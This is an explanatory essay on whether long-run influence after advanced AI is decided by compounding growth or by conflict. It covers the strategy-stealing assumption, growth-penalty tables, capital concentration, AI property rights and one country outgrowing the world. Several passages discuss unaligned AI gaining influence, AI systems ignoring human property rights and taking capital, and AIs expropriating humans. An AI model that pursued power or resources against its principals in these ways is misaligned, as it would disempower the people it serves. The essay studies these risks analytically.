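# How much long-run influence is decided by conflict rather than by growth

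## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what the people they work for want. Most writing on the subject is about how to solve it. A smaller body of work considers a later world in which some people have AI systems that serve them faithfully, other systems pursue their own aims, and everybody competes for influence over a future that may last a very long time. The worry is that some owners of faithful systems will be slow, careful, or unwilling to do certain things, and that their rivals won't be.

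In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a fairly hopeful answer. In his example, unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 percent. Humans might then hope that, on average across possible outcomes, at least 99 percent of the universe's resources will go to things humans like. Jessica Taylor, another AI researcher, had already argued for this by symmetry. If the humans are split into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, then each group should end up with as much as the AI does.

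The symmetry holds only if the humans can do as well as the AI, a premise Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that whatever plan an unaligned AI might follow to gain power over the distant future, a group of humans about as large has a matching plan that would win them roughly as much flexible influence. The term comes from game theory, where one player "steals" a strategy by playing what the other could have played. Christiano explained to a commenter that the aligned system uses whatever procedure the rival used to find its plan and acts on the result, so it doesn't need to spy on the rival.

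Flexible influence means resources and power whose final use the holder can decide later. Money in a bank, empty land, computers and a seat at a negotiation are all flexible, but a mountain of paperclips (the stock example of something a badly designed AI might want) is not. Flexibility matters because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run. An AI with a fixed goal can plan directly for it, while a human principal (the person or group an AI acts for) needs a system that will gather resources and power before anyone has decided what to use them for. The commenter Wei Dai doubted that this works, because a system that serves its user's near-term wishes has no long-term goal to plan from. Christiano replied that even a system that understood nothing about its user could look for a strategy that helps with a wide variety of long-term goals.

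He admits that he has no clean argument for the assumption. His case is roughly that groups with different preferences should tend towards efficient outcomes over time, because any other outcome leaves a change available that all of them would prefer, though bargaining can break down. What can be achieved in the very long run depends mostly on distant stars. Decisions made now may shift the date of space colonisation by decades, which is very little compared with the millions of millennia that astronomical events take. So, extinction aside, present decisions matter mainly because they affect how much weight each set of preferences ends up with, and much of that weight comes from the resources the holders of those preferences control. An aligned AI can gather resources exactly as an unaligned one would, "except the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account instead".

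Other strategies are harder to copy. For example, a minority gains little by copying a majority that favours partners who share its values, although a majority can copy a minority that does this. In a parliament with obscure rules, a manoeuvre that helps one set of values may have no equivalent that helps another. A group may then have to keep open the option of setting up a different parliament, and Christiano is unsure whether even that would be enough.

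Christiano concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to the truth that people can mostly act as if it were. He lists eleven ways it could fail, starting with failure to solve alignment and including threats and recklessness. Twenty-three forum readers estimated the probability that the approximation is good enough. Their median was 28 percent, and only four went above 50. This was a straw poll of self-selected readers, but the assumption is clearly not a consensus even among people who take the question seriously. Wei Dai thought it made more sense as a goal to work towards than as an assumption, and Christiano agreed that the goal needed a better name. Rohin Shah, summarising the post for a newsletter, expected humans with aligned AI and 99 percent of resources to keep those resources, provided that they weren't fighting among themselves.

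### Why growth makes restraint look cheap

Shah's proviso matters a lot because people compete in very different ways. When a baker buys flour from a miller, both come out ahead. Trade and investment of this sort are positive-sum, meaning that all parties can gain in absolute terms. Poker among friends is zero-sum, since whatever one player wins the others lose. Two heirs who fight over a house in court until legal fees have used up half its value are in a negative-sum conflict, which destroys part of what they are fighting over.

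The optimistic argument about AI relies on the claim that most influence comes from positive-sum growth, where actors lose little by showing restraint. This wording is a reconstruction from several of Christiano's texts, not a quotation.

The idea that restraint sacrifices little comes mainly from the 2019 post. Christiano thinks copying works best for gathering resources, and he expects people's short-term preferences to be mostly compatible with defending themselves and acquiring more. On that view, a principal gives up little by accepting slower or less effective competition for the sake of caution, reflection or scruples. But he concedes that people may care about how they acquire resources, and that an agent without such scruples could pull ahead. If those preferences are strong, he writes, the assumption probably fails unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. He doubts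 that the effect is large, but says he isn't confident.

The part of the claim about growth is older. *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (Christiano, 2014) sets out a deliberately naive model in which whoever controls resources at one moment controls what those resources produce by the next. If everyone reinvests everything, the world grows but each person's share stays the same, so someone with 1 percent today may have 1 percent for a very long time. People who consume instead of investing slowly lose share to those who invest.

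Christiano called this model "empirically untenable" for the present world, for several reasons. The most important resources are people, and nobody can fix what the next generation will value. An owner of 1 percent of the world's capital collects only about 0.3 percent of world output, because most output goes to wages, and governments would probably tax or confiscate much of even that. Owners also die, and the managers who take over want something slightly different. Christiano thinks machine intelligence could reverse each of these conditions. An owner of 1 percent of the world's resources would own about 1 percent of its machine workers, and so collect 1 percent of the income from labour. Owners could probably, in time, choose the values of those machines directly, and a machine manager could stay in its post indefinitely. If machines also won political representation, he sees no particular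 reason why redistribution would work against any one owner's values.

None of this explains why others would leave a slow party in peace while its capital compounds. Christiano addressed that in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. If property were really secure, he said, people could opt out of the hurry, keep their land and resources, and "take things really slow and careful". Property isn't that secure, and one result is violent conflict. The other is that faster technological progress tends to bring a larger share of resources, since most are still unclaimed. He expects a country ten years ahead of another in technology to expand into space first and, over the very long run, to claim more there.

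So restraint gives up little only if an owner can hold on to what it has and the unclaimed remainder doesn't go to whoever arrives first. These texts also don't estimate how much influence peaceful growth will decide, so "most" is the least supported word in the reconstruction's phrase "most influence".

### Shares, and the ways they move

A share is one party's fraction of all influence. Shares always add up to one, so any gain in one party's share is a loss for others, even when it comes from friendly dealings. Not all competition over the future is a fight, though the fixed total can make it look like one. A party can also lose share in a growing economy, even if everybody is getting richer.

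Suppose two countries, A and B, each start with 100 units of wealth and trade peacefully. A grows at 3 percent a year and B at 2 percent. After fifty years A has about 438 units and B about 269. B is much richer than before, but its share of the combined wealth has fallen from 50 percent to 38. Suppose instead that A attacks in the first year and seizes 24 of B's 100 units without destroying anything. B's share is again 38 percent, but it has only 76 units left. These outcomes are very different for B's inhabitants, but equivalent to someone who cares only about what fraction of the far future B will steer. Christiano's point about the stars is the reason to look at fractions. If present choices barely change the total that people can eventually reach, what remains to be decided is mostly how that total is divided.

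A shift in influence, then, can happen because the parties grew at different rates or because one took from another. Christiano's example of unequal growth starts again from unaligned AI with 1 percent of resources. If the AI spends everything it has on influencing the future and the humans spend only a tenth, the AI might end up with around 10 percent of the influence (the exact figure is a little over 9) without taking any of the humans' resources. Christiano treats this as a one-time advantage, which a majority might even reverse, for instance by taxing savers.

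A restrained principal can respond to a faster-growing rival by investing in the same things, but seizure is harder to counter. The 2014 model does cover losses of that general kind. If random events destroy some wealth, growth is slower for everyone. If the losses go to lucky strangers, being on the lookout for such windfalls is one more kind of capital, which an owner can hold in proportion like any other. Christiano concludes that someone who starts with a given percentage can keep it. This works for losses that are small, frequent and spread around, but not for a war that decides who rules, because the winner would decide whether to honour any stake the loser held in its victory.

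*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, a blog post on the same subject, assumes that humanity as a whole starts with 100 percent of power and infers that, if humanity doesn't want to give power up, it can lose it only by making a mistake. That is reasonable for a party that holds all the power, but a country or movement that starts with a tenth can lose it to a stronger neighbour without making any mistake.

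A war that destroys a fifth of what each side owns is a disaster, but it leaves their shares unchanged. Joe Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), distinguishes this kind of waste from a shift in shares. Both sides in an arms race would prefer smaller arsenals, so both have a reason to make a deal, and he is optimistic that better technology will help people do so. He is more worried about cases where the strategy-stealing assumption fails. These include a rival that will lie, cheat and steal when good agents won't, and agents that get ahead by being less reflective or less cautious. His hardest case is a rival that wants only to grow and consume, and so has no interest in a deal to slow down. Carlsmith thinks the assumption "may well be false in important ways", and that the best futures would require preventing or constraining some kinds of competition,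 though he also finds that remedy frightening.

### Competing without hurrying

The optimists hope this will give people time to think. Christiano (2021), in *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, describes two people, Alice and Bob, who disagree about what the future should look like. They could agree to stop competing while they think it over. That would be hard, because they would have to halt economic development as well as fighting, or one of them would come out of the pause with an advantage. Instead they can hand the competition to AI systems that "make money and fight wars and keep them safe". Alice and Bob can then work out what they want at their own pace, and afterwards tell their systems how to use the influence the systems have gathered. If the systems are competent enough to protect them, the conclusions Alice and Bob reach don't depend much on the competition.

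Christiano includes war among the things the AI systems do. He assumes that someone who deliberates slowly can delegate the fighting to AI systems that act quickly. This is plausible if slowness is the only disadvantage, since a general can fight as hard as any other while his employer is still reading philosophy. But if Alice forbids her systems to strike first, to deceive, or to deploy untested weapons, those rules still restrict them in a conflict, even though she has delegated the fighting.

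In the comments on that post, Christiano gives his prototype of a successful separation as "secure property rights + high quality of life for everyone", the same condition as in the podcast. He estimates that each year of delay loses something like a billionth of the future's value, so waiting does little harm in itself. The danger is what others do in the meantime. His best guess, which he called not very likely, was that many people would take years or decades to make their decisions, and that quick agreements made beforehand would spare them "a huge competitive hit" for moving slowly. The hope therefore depends at least as much on people keeping those agreements as on the mathematics of growth.

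How much conflict weakens the argument depends on three things. The first is how often decisive conflicts occur, meaning wars, coups or races whose results fix shares of influence for a very long time. If they are rare enough, growth mostly determines those shares and Christiano's approximation holds. The second is how much restraint lowers the chance of winning. If the cautious win as often as the reckless, war redistributes influence without putting the cautious at a disadvantage. The third is how long the results last. The loser misses a few decades of growth if a conquest unravels within a generation, but may lose its whole share if the settlement is irreversible.

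## How much does restraint cost when influence comes from saving and investment?

Even if nobody fights, a restrained party can lose most of its share of total wealth if restraint slows its growth every year. Suppose two parties start with equal wealth and reinvest what they earn. The restrained party tests each new machine for longer, or turns down investments it finds distasteful, so its growth rate is lower than its rival's by a fraction e. If e is 0.1 and the rival grows at 3 percent a year, the restrained party grows at 2.7 percent.

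By the time the rival has multiplied its wealth by some factor G, the restrained party has multiplied its own by G¹⁻ᵉ. Dividing one by the other, the restrained party has G⁻ᵉ times as much as its rival, so its share of the total is 1/(1 + Gᵉ). The number of years drops out. An economy growing at 3 percent needs about 700 years to become a billion times larger, and one growing at 30 percent needs about 80, but the restrained party ends up with the same share either way. From a start of 50 percent, it is left with:

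| Growth penalty (e) | After 1,000-fold growth | After million-fold growth | After billion-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 47% | 45% |
| 5% | 41% | 33% | 26% |
| 10% | 33% | 20% | 11% |
| 25% | 15% | 3% | 0.6% |

The Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much power as humanity now uses, so there is room for billion-fold growth. A lasting penalty therefore has little effect on influence only if it is very small or growth ends soon.

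A large starting share gives some protection. With a 10 percent penalty on the growth rate and billion-fold growth, humans who start with 99 percent, as in Christiano's example, still end with 93 percent, while a movement that starts with 10 percent ends with 1.4 percent.

A one-time loss is much less serious than a lower growth rate. If two parties start with equal wealth and one gives up a tenth of its share today, then grows as fast as its rival, it keeps 47 percent of the total however large the economy becomes. Christiano's example of an AI that turns 1 percent of resources into about 10 percent of influence involves a one-time loss of this kind. The humans devote only a tenth of their resources to the future, but that tenth compounds as fast as the AI's capital, so their handicap never gets worse. If they instead spent nine-tenths of every year's returns, their growth rate would fall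 by 90 percent and they would eventually lose nearly all their influence.

Caution can work either way. A party that stops for five years to think, while its rival grows at 3 percent, ends up with 46 percent. If the rival is growing at 30 percent, the same pause leaves it with 21 percent, which is a lot to pay, but it pays only once. Adopting every new technology five years late costs the same as a single pause, as long as the steps follow each other at the rival's pace. But if safety testing makes every step take a tenth longer, growth is about 9 percent slower for as long as growth lasts. (All this assumes a steady growth rate. Under superexponential growth, where the rate itself rises as the economy gets larger, leads can widen faster.)

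### Does selection favour the patient?

Spending slows growth just as caution does. An owner who reinvests 90 percent of its returns grows a tenth more slowly than one who reinvests everything, and the table shows where that leads. Christiano made a hopeful argument out of this in 2013. Anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to save, stay safe and expand now, whatever they eventually want to do with the proceeds, while people who care mostly about the near term spend their resources and fade out. "What natural selection selects for is patience", he wrote. He thought this hadn't happened in the past because animals don't plan far ahead and parents can't reliably pass on their values, though machines might remove the second obstacle. (A similar argument about space favours civilisations that postpone consumption until they have finished expanding.)

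Christiano also expected people's long-term values to be fairly decent and, in his view, only modestly worse than his own. If so, the people who gain long-run influence through selection will be altruists rather than misers.

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, disputes each step. Crawford uses the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, in which a group's share x changes at the rate x × (f − f̄), where f is how fast the group spreads and f̄ is the population average. This is the same calculation as the growth penalty, with values in place of capital. If people who care about the long run and have good values start as 1 percent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, against 1 for everyone else, they make up about 60 percent after ten steps. Crawford then adds a group of fanatics who care just as much about the long run, start at 0.2 percent and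 spread at 1.8. The well-meaning group now rises to just over 20 percent and then shrinks, while the fanatics keep growing.

Patient groups don't necessarily have good values. Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to keep such an advantage forever. The spreading rates are invented to illustrate what could happen, and can't be used to estimate how likely it is.

Crawford expects people who think hard about the long run to hesitate over drastic or irreversible steps, because they tend to notice how much is at stake, how little they can predict, and how unsure they are of their own values. Someone with short-term aims may reshape an institution for decades without hesitating, and a fanatic may be willing to seize power and silence critics. So the long-term thinkers whom Christiano expected to gain influence through saving may also lose some of it through caution. Crawford concludes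 that we can't know which effect is larger. That seems right, but it doesn't undermine Christiano's narrower point that, among owners who differ only in how much they save, those who save more end up with more influence.

### Capital in the 22nd century

Christiano pointed out in 2014 that savings rates are nowhere near 100 percent and that patient investors don't dominate the world economy. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025 by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, makes a longer case that they one day could. It starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. Extra tools are of little use without extra workers to use them, so when the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages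 rose. Capital's share of income in developed countries has stayed between 20 and 40 percent. They argue that once robots can replace the workers, accumulating capital will no longer lower its returns in this way, and its share will rise towards 100 percent.

Ownership would then decide nearly everything, and it is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 if everybody has the same amount and 1 if one person has it all. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of those shares and the poorest half own 1 percent. If everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks, income inequality would settle at a Gini of perhaps 0.95. The highest on record for any country is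 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

It would settle there only if savings and returns were equal, and Trammell and Patel don't expect either to be. Large investors can buy into young private companies that small investors can't. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now, and Trammell and Patel think this trend may continue because outsiders find it hard to value a company whose main asset is secret technology. A small party would then fall behind because of its size, even before its scruples put it at any disadvantage.

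Influence also depends on how investors handle risk. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and a bet on heads pays even money, the Kelly rule, a formula for maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, is to stake 20 percent of your wealth each time. This gives long-run growth of about 2 percent per bet. A cautious bettor who stakes 10 percent gets 1.5 percent, a growth penalty of 25 percent (the bottom row of the table). A reckless bettor who stakes 40 percent slowly loses money. Trammell and Patel cite a result that if everybody saves equally and has access to the same investments, people who invest roughly by the Kelly rule almost certainly end up owning nearly everything, given enough time.

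In their account, the people who end up with the most wealth are those who start out richest, save most, invest most nearly by the Kelly criterion, which maximizes long-run growth, and can best commit themselves and their descendants to keep doing so. A family that spent its fortune could never earn it back, because wages would no longer be a way to become rich. This partly favors a restrained principal, since reckless gambling loses and a principal can commit to saving now and decide later what the savings are for. But refusing a profitable line of business on principle lowers returns every year, and a principal that wants to stay free to change its mind about saving is at a disadvantage against one that has bound itself to save.

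Economists have mostly disputed the step from "capital's share rises" to "capital's share reaches 100 percent". Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds only two routes to that endpoint. Either machines become perfect substitutes for people, leaving no task in which humans have a comparative advantage, or capital accumulates without limit. The second route requires the return on capital, after wear and obsolescence, to stay above what savers demand for waiting (say 3 to 5 percent a year), however much capital already exists. Fast progress makes this harder because it makes last year's machines obsolete. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30 percent of their value a year. On Albrecht's numbers, such a chip would have to earn 33 to 35 percent a year before anyone wanted to buy another. Albrecht finds it plausible that capital's share could rise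 to 60 or 70 percent and then level off.

Other economists look at what people will want to buy. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas expects spending to move to a "relational sector", where customers pay partly for the work to be done by a human. In Forethought's follow-up, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell accepts that in the most straightforward models wages rise even after machines can do everything people can, since people keep a comparative advantage in something. But labour's share of income can still shrink towards nothing if capital income grows faster.

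These replies weaken the forecast that early owners will end up with everything. Wages give everybody new income each year that doesn't depend on what their grandparents saved. If capital also stops piling up, total growth may be modest, and then a small penalty makes little difference. The replies are less reassuring for people who save little. In Albrecht's model, the return on capital falls until it only just rewards savers for waiting. If some savers are more patient than others, the most patient can keep accumulating until the return is too low for everyone else, who then prefer to spend down their savings. Ownership can therefore shift slowly to the most patient savers even in an economy that isn't growing.

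### Who makes sure that property is respected?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises ("This is basic math") but challenges the premises, several of which they leave unstated. He says the conclusion requires humans to remain the main owners of capital and to keep making sensible decisions while surrounded by far more capable minds. It also requires everyone to respect private property forever and at any scale, even that of galaxies. Work on economic policy tends to set this problem aside. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), for instance, warns that sufficiently capable AI might ignore human property rights and take all physical capital, then surveys policies on the assumption that this doesn't happen.

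*The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi, argues that a stronger party can have good reason to respect a weaker one's property, and uses Alaska as an example. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is about 1 trillion dollars, and the other 49 states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and win the civil war that followed. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone would then wonder who was next, and people who expect to be robbed stop working and investing. If AI systems could earn wages and own things, they would depend on the same property system, and robbing humans would put their own holdings at risk. This doesn't require them to like humans or have any use for human labour. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, makes a related case that many small, repeated trades between humans and AIs would support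 peace, though it also lists ways catastrophic conflict could still break out.

Assadi's main historical evidence is Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, seized crops and banned private trade. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with Filan, Assadi said that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent, and that Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60 percent of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so expropriation can't explain all of this. But Lenin did reverse the policy within a few years.

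Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that property rights are useful because they get productive people to work and invest, so a society could take everything from those who produce nothing and reassure everyone else that they were safe. Assadi replied that every AI system can expect newer models to make it obsolete. If the AIs agree that those who produce nothing may be robbed, each is agreeing to be robbed itself once it is obsolete. Filan noted that this argument depends on AI progress continuing, and on older systems being unable to upgrade themselves to stay useful.

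History supports Filan's objection. The Bolsheviks abolished property for nearly everyone, but many governments have robbed one group while still protecting the rest. In Assadi's own example, the United States broke its treaties with the Cherokees and took their land. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and wars with them became more costly. But American property law survived well enough. Mowshowitz expects AIs to similarly take from humans while respecting each other's claims.

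Assadi accepts that the argument fails in some cases. A single AI that quickly surpassed everyone else wouldn't need other people's confidence. The usual explanation of how that would happen is a runaway improvement in AI software, which Assadi gave a 5 to 10 percent chance. AIs that could coordinate almost perfectly wouldn't need property rights either. When two societies with no shared institutions meet suddenly, the weaker one may lose everything, as the Tasmanians did to British settlers in the nineteenth century. Assadi's case is strongest for a world of many owners, human and AI, who grow into one legal system together and can't tell which of them will be weak later. A restrained principal that has already fallen far behind in a world with a few dominant owners can't rely on the argument.

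Owners can also lose their position without anybody breaking the law. Europe's landed aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and political power, and over one or two centuries it lost its dominance, in many countries peacefully. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, expects the same for humans who own everything at the start of an AI boom. New kinds of capital grow fastest, such as factories then and perhaps AI systems and computing power now. Owners can't just buy a share of everything, because most of the growth happens in new firms that outsiders can't easily invest in. Founders and managers also know more than investors and keep part of the gains.

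Millidge argues that even a small, repeated loss of share is enough for the old owners to lose control. Suppose their share of the economy shrinks by 1 percent each time the economy doubles. After billion-fold growth, which is about thirty doublings, they would hold 74 percent of their original share. If it shrank by 10 percent each time, they would hold 4 percent. Millidge thinks incumbents today capture less than half of new value, so the actual loss could be larger still. The owners might live better than ever and still lose control over the economy's direction.

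One reader of the forum version of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* objected that the aristocracy was never one class with one interest. The comparison with the aristocracy also assumes that AI agents keep what they earn. If AI systems are faithful, the value that existing owners lose goes to whichever human principals back the new industries first. Humanity as a whole keeps its share, but slow principals lose share to quick ones. Faithful AI advisers should help a cautious owner spot the new industries, so how much share it loses depends on how long its caution keeps it from buying in.

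All of these arguments depend on the state, which decides what an owner actually owns and can use that power to protect parties that grow slowly. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a Britain in which a foreign AI company takes about 13 percent of national output every period in licence fees. If taxes don't reach those fees, the foreign owners reinvest them and end up with most of the country's capital. A levy on digital services limits their share to about half, and the most effective policy limits it to about 40 percent. Trammell and Patel favour a steep worldwide tax on capital, and they also mention a minimum spending rate, which would stop the thriftiest owners from outgrowing everyone else. Under such laws, a restrained principal could grow slowly and still keep up. But governments would have to agree on the rates, because capital moves easily between countries.

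All of this assumes that the state still answers to people who own little and produce nothing. A comment under Patel's *Give AIs a stake in the future* points out that groups which lost all their economic power have rarely, if ever, kept their political power. Trammell and Patel are more hopeful, because people can get power from their ability to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and the ability to destroy, with engineered viruses for example, may remain widespread. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit replied in a comment that viruses threaten humans far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that such a state would have good reason to limit the number of dangerous humans. Trammell and Patel concede that a ruling group with a robotic army could put down a revolt without popular support. Such a group could also refuse to pay taxes or to respect other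 people's property rights.

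## Can peaceful growth alone leave one winner?

With steady growth, a party loses share by growing more slowly than its rivals or by pausing. If growth speeds up as economies get larger, a party can lose nearly all of its share just by starting out smaller. The researcher Tom Davidson makes this argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He thinks the country that leads in AI could eventually produce more than 99 percent of world output without attacking anyone. It might then have what Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. Davidson describes the essay as speculative, and he leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

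### Why a larger economy pulls away

In recent history, output has doubled roughly every 30 years. Suppose two economies produce 60 and 40 units and both grow at 3 percent a year. After a century, each is about 19 times larger, and the first still produces 60 percent of their combined output.

Davidson expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can do both the mental and the physical work people do. At present a country can't spend its extra output on extra workers, because children take twenty years to grow up. With AGI it could spend output on more machine labour, which would produce more output, which would pay for more labour. Growth would then become superexponential. In the simplest version the growth rate is proportional to output, so an economy that starts at Y₀ produces after t years

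Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where k sets the speed. As t approaches 1/(kY₀), the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and output grows without limit. A larger economy gets there sooner. Here are the economies of 60 and 40 again, with no trade or exchange of technology between them, and with k chosen so that the larger one starts at 3 percent growth:

| Years | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Larger one's share |
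|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 3% | 40 | 2% | 60% |
| 16.7 | 120 | 6% | 60 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 600 | 30% | 100 | 5% | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 300% | 118 | 5.9% | 98% |

After 33⅓ years the larger economy's output becomes infinite. By then the smaller one has reached 40/(1 − 40/60), or 120. Its people are three times as rich as at the start if their numbers haven't changed, but its share of total output has fallen from 40 percent to zero.

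No real economy can get to that point. Energy and raw materials are finite, and factories need time to build other factories. So the equation can describe growth only for a while, and the outcome depends on how fast growth becomes before something stops it. Davidson also measures the lead in years. If one country's output is 50 percent larger than another's and both grow at 3 percent, the first is about 14 years ahead. If both then follow the same accelerating path, the leader stays 14 years ahead. But once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large.

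The gap closes if growth stops, because the follower reaches the same ceiling 14 years later. Davidson accepts this but thinks a leader could make its position permanent by claiming new resources, mainly in space, while still ahead.

The equation also assumes that an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, which is a very strong effect. If an economy ten times as large grew only 26 percent faster, the smaller economy would still lose most of its share, but only after an enormous amount of growth. The larger economy would increase its share from 60 percent to 69 percent after growing a thousandfold, and to 94 percent after growing a billionfold.

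Growth may not speed up with size. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that models of this kind are highly sensitive to returns to investment. If returns diminish even slightly, growth eventually settles down, and if they increase, output accelerates towards infinity. Published forecasts vary widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists one, based on work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, in which AI adds about 0.12 percent a year to output, and another, from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which economies grow by 30 percent a year or more.

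*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates from American industrial data that a fully automated economy could double its output about every year. It calculates how fast the whole economy could copy itself if labour were free, using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. At that speed, an economy with a 14-year lead would produce about 16,000 times as much as the one behind it, even if growth never accelerated further.

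### Who could get past half of world output?

Real countries trade, and if the United States and Britain trade freely, they grow more like one large economy than like two separate ones. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading, the rest of the world could trade among itself and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country, or a group of countries that trade together, needs more than half of world output before it can pull away from everyone else. It can then refuse any deal that would make it lose its lead. He doubts that a smaller country could bargain its way up to half, because refusing to trade would only shrink its share.

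Davidson argues that one country could come to produce more than half of world output, comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution, when, he writes, Britain's share rose eightfold. The United States now produces one unit for every three produced elsewhere. If that ratio rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would produce about 72 percent of the total. The same increase would take China from about 1:4 to 8:4, or two-thirds of the total.

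The eightfold rise took nearly four centuries, mostly before industrialisation. Angus Maddison's table *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D.* puts Britain at 1.1 percent of world output in 1500, 2.9 percent in 1700, 5.2 percent in 1820 and 9.1 percent in 1870, though the figures before 1870 are partly guesswork. Since 1700 is well before the usual starting date of the Industrial Revolution, industrialisation can account for about a threefold rise at most. With a threefold rise, the same calculation gives the United States about 51 percent and China about 44. This weakens the comparison considerably, because such a narrow majority could easily disappear.

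Britain's share of world output also didn't keep rising. By 1913 it had fallen to 8.3 percent, while the American share had grown from 8.9 percent in 1870 to 19 percent. Britain was the first country to industrialise, but it produced less than a tenth of world output in every year Maddison covers, and other countries were soon using its technology.

A group of allies could reach half of world output sooner. On Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce about 50.5 percent. Without Australia, their share would be 49 percent.

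Even a country with more than half of world output would depend on foreign suppliers. Making advanced chips, for example, requires machines from the Dutch company ASML, and a country that cut itself off would have to develop that technology itself. Davidson replies that other countries would lose output too. If the end of trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, a country that had produced 60 percent of the world total would still produce 60 percent. It could also reduce its trade gradually, so that its output never fell. And if economies were doubling every few weeks, growth would soon make up even a large loss.

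This works only if the damage is about equal on both sides. If the leader's output fell to a third and everyone else's fell to half, a 60 to 40 lead would become a tie at 20 each. A leader that depended on a few foreign firms for its chips could well lose more than its rivals.

### Can a leader keep its technology to itself?

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Countries behind the frontier can copy discoveries that the leader has to make for itself. In the twentieth century, countries such as Japan and China grew much faster than the United States by adopting technologies developed elsewhere. He thinks AI may spread just as easily. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph of how the model's performance improved with more computing time, and Davidson thinks the graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. A rival that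 can buy access to an AI system can also train its own on the outputs, and one that can buy a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

The leader's companies would help technology spread, because they could make a lot of money by selling it. Suppose American firms have AI systems that can design and run factories. Most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries, so those firms would compete to sell their services abroad. An American AI system might teach workers in Germany to build advanced robots with German machines. The first robots would be in Germany, and so would the robots they built. A single American company that controlled the AI could charge enough to keep most of the profit, but if several companies competed, German manufacturers might keep most of it.

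To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid sales that both sides wanted. Each firm considers its own profit from a sale and ignores that foreigners also learn how to make the product. A perfectly coordinated country could charge foreigners for that knowledge, but a normal country would probably have to ban many of the sales, which would lower its own output and everyone else's. Davidson thinks many Americans would object to making friendly democracies poorer so that their own country could dominate. He can more easily imagine this being attempted by a small group that had seized power in a coup, or by a group of democracies trying to outgrow authoritarian states. Export controls on AI chips are already a step towards the second.

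Technology doesn't spread evenly even when nobody blocks it. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that people in Singapore used Claude, Anthropic's AI system, 4.6 times as much as expected from the country's population, while people in Nigeria used it only 0.2 times as much. If heavy users also gain the most in productivity, poor countries could stop catching up with rich ones. But these figures cover only one company's product, and low use in 2025 is weak evidence about which countries could copy factories and robots later.

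A majority may also hold back from outgrowing everyone else because doing so would set a precedent. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them trade only with each other and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who see this coming may prefer a rule that nobody gets left behind. In Assadi's similar example about Alaska, the other states hold back partly because each might be next.

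Davidson doesn't think this fear would stop a determined group. People stage coups even though a successful coup makes the next one easier. Allies might share an ideology that no smaller faction could rally around, or use AI to make promises they couldn't break. And if the majority is a single country, its government can keep half the economy from splitting off. One reader of the essay asked where that government would get its power if a few owners of AI held nearly all the wealth and no longer needed the population. In that case, the winner of the contest might be a much smaller group than a country.

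Davidson thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether any country would make that effort.

### Could a single company do it?

A company would find it easier to coordinate, since its managers can refuse to sell whatever would help competitors catch up. Davidson imagines a company that is first to automate AI research and then protects its lead by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules, or sabotaging its rivals. For a time, the company controls nearly all the world's mental labour, because AI does far more of it than people can.

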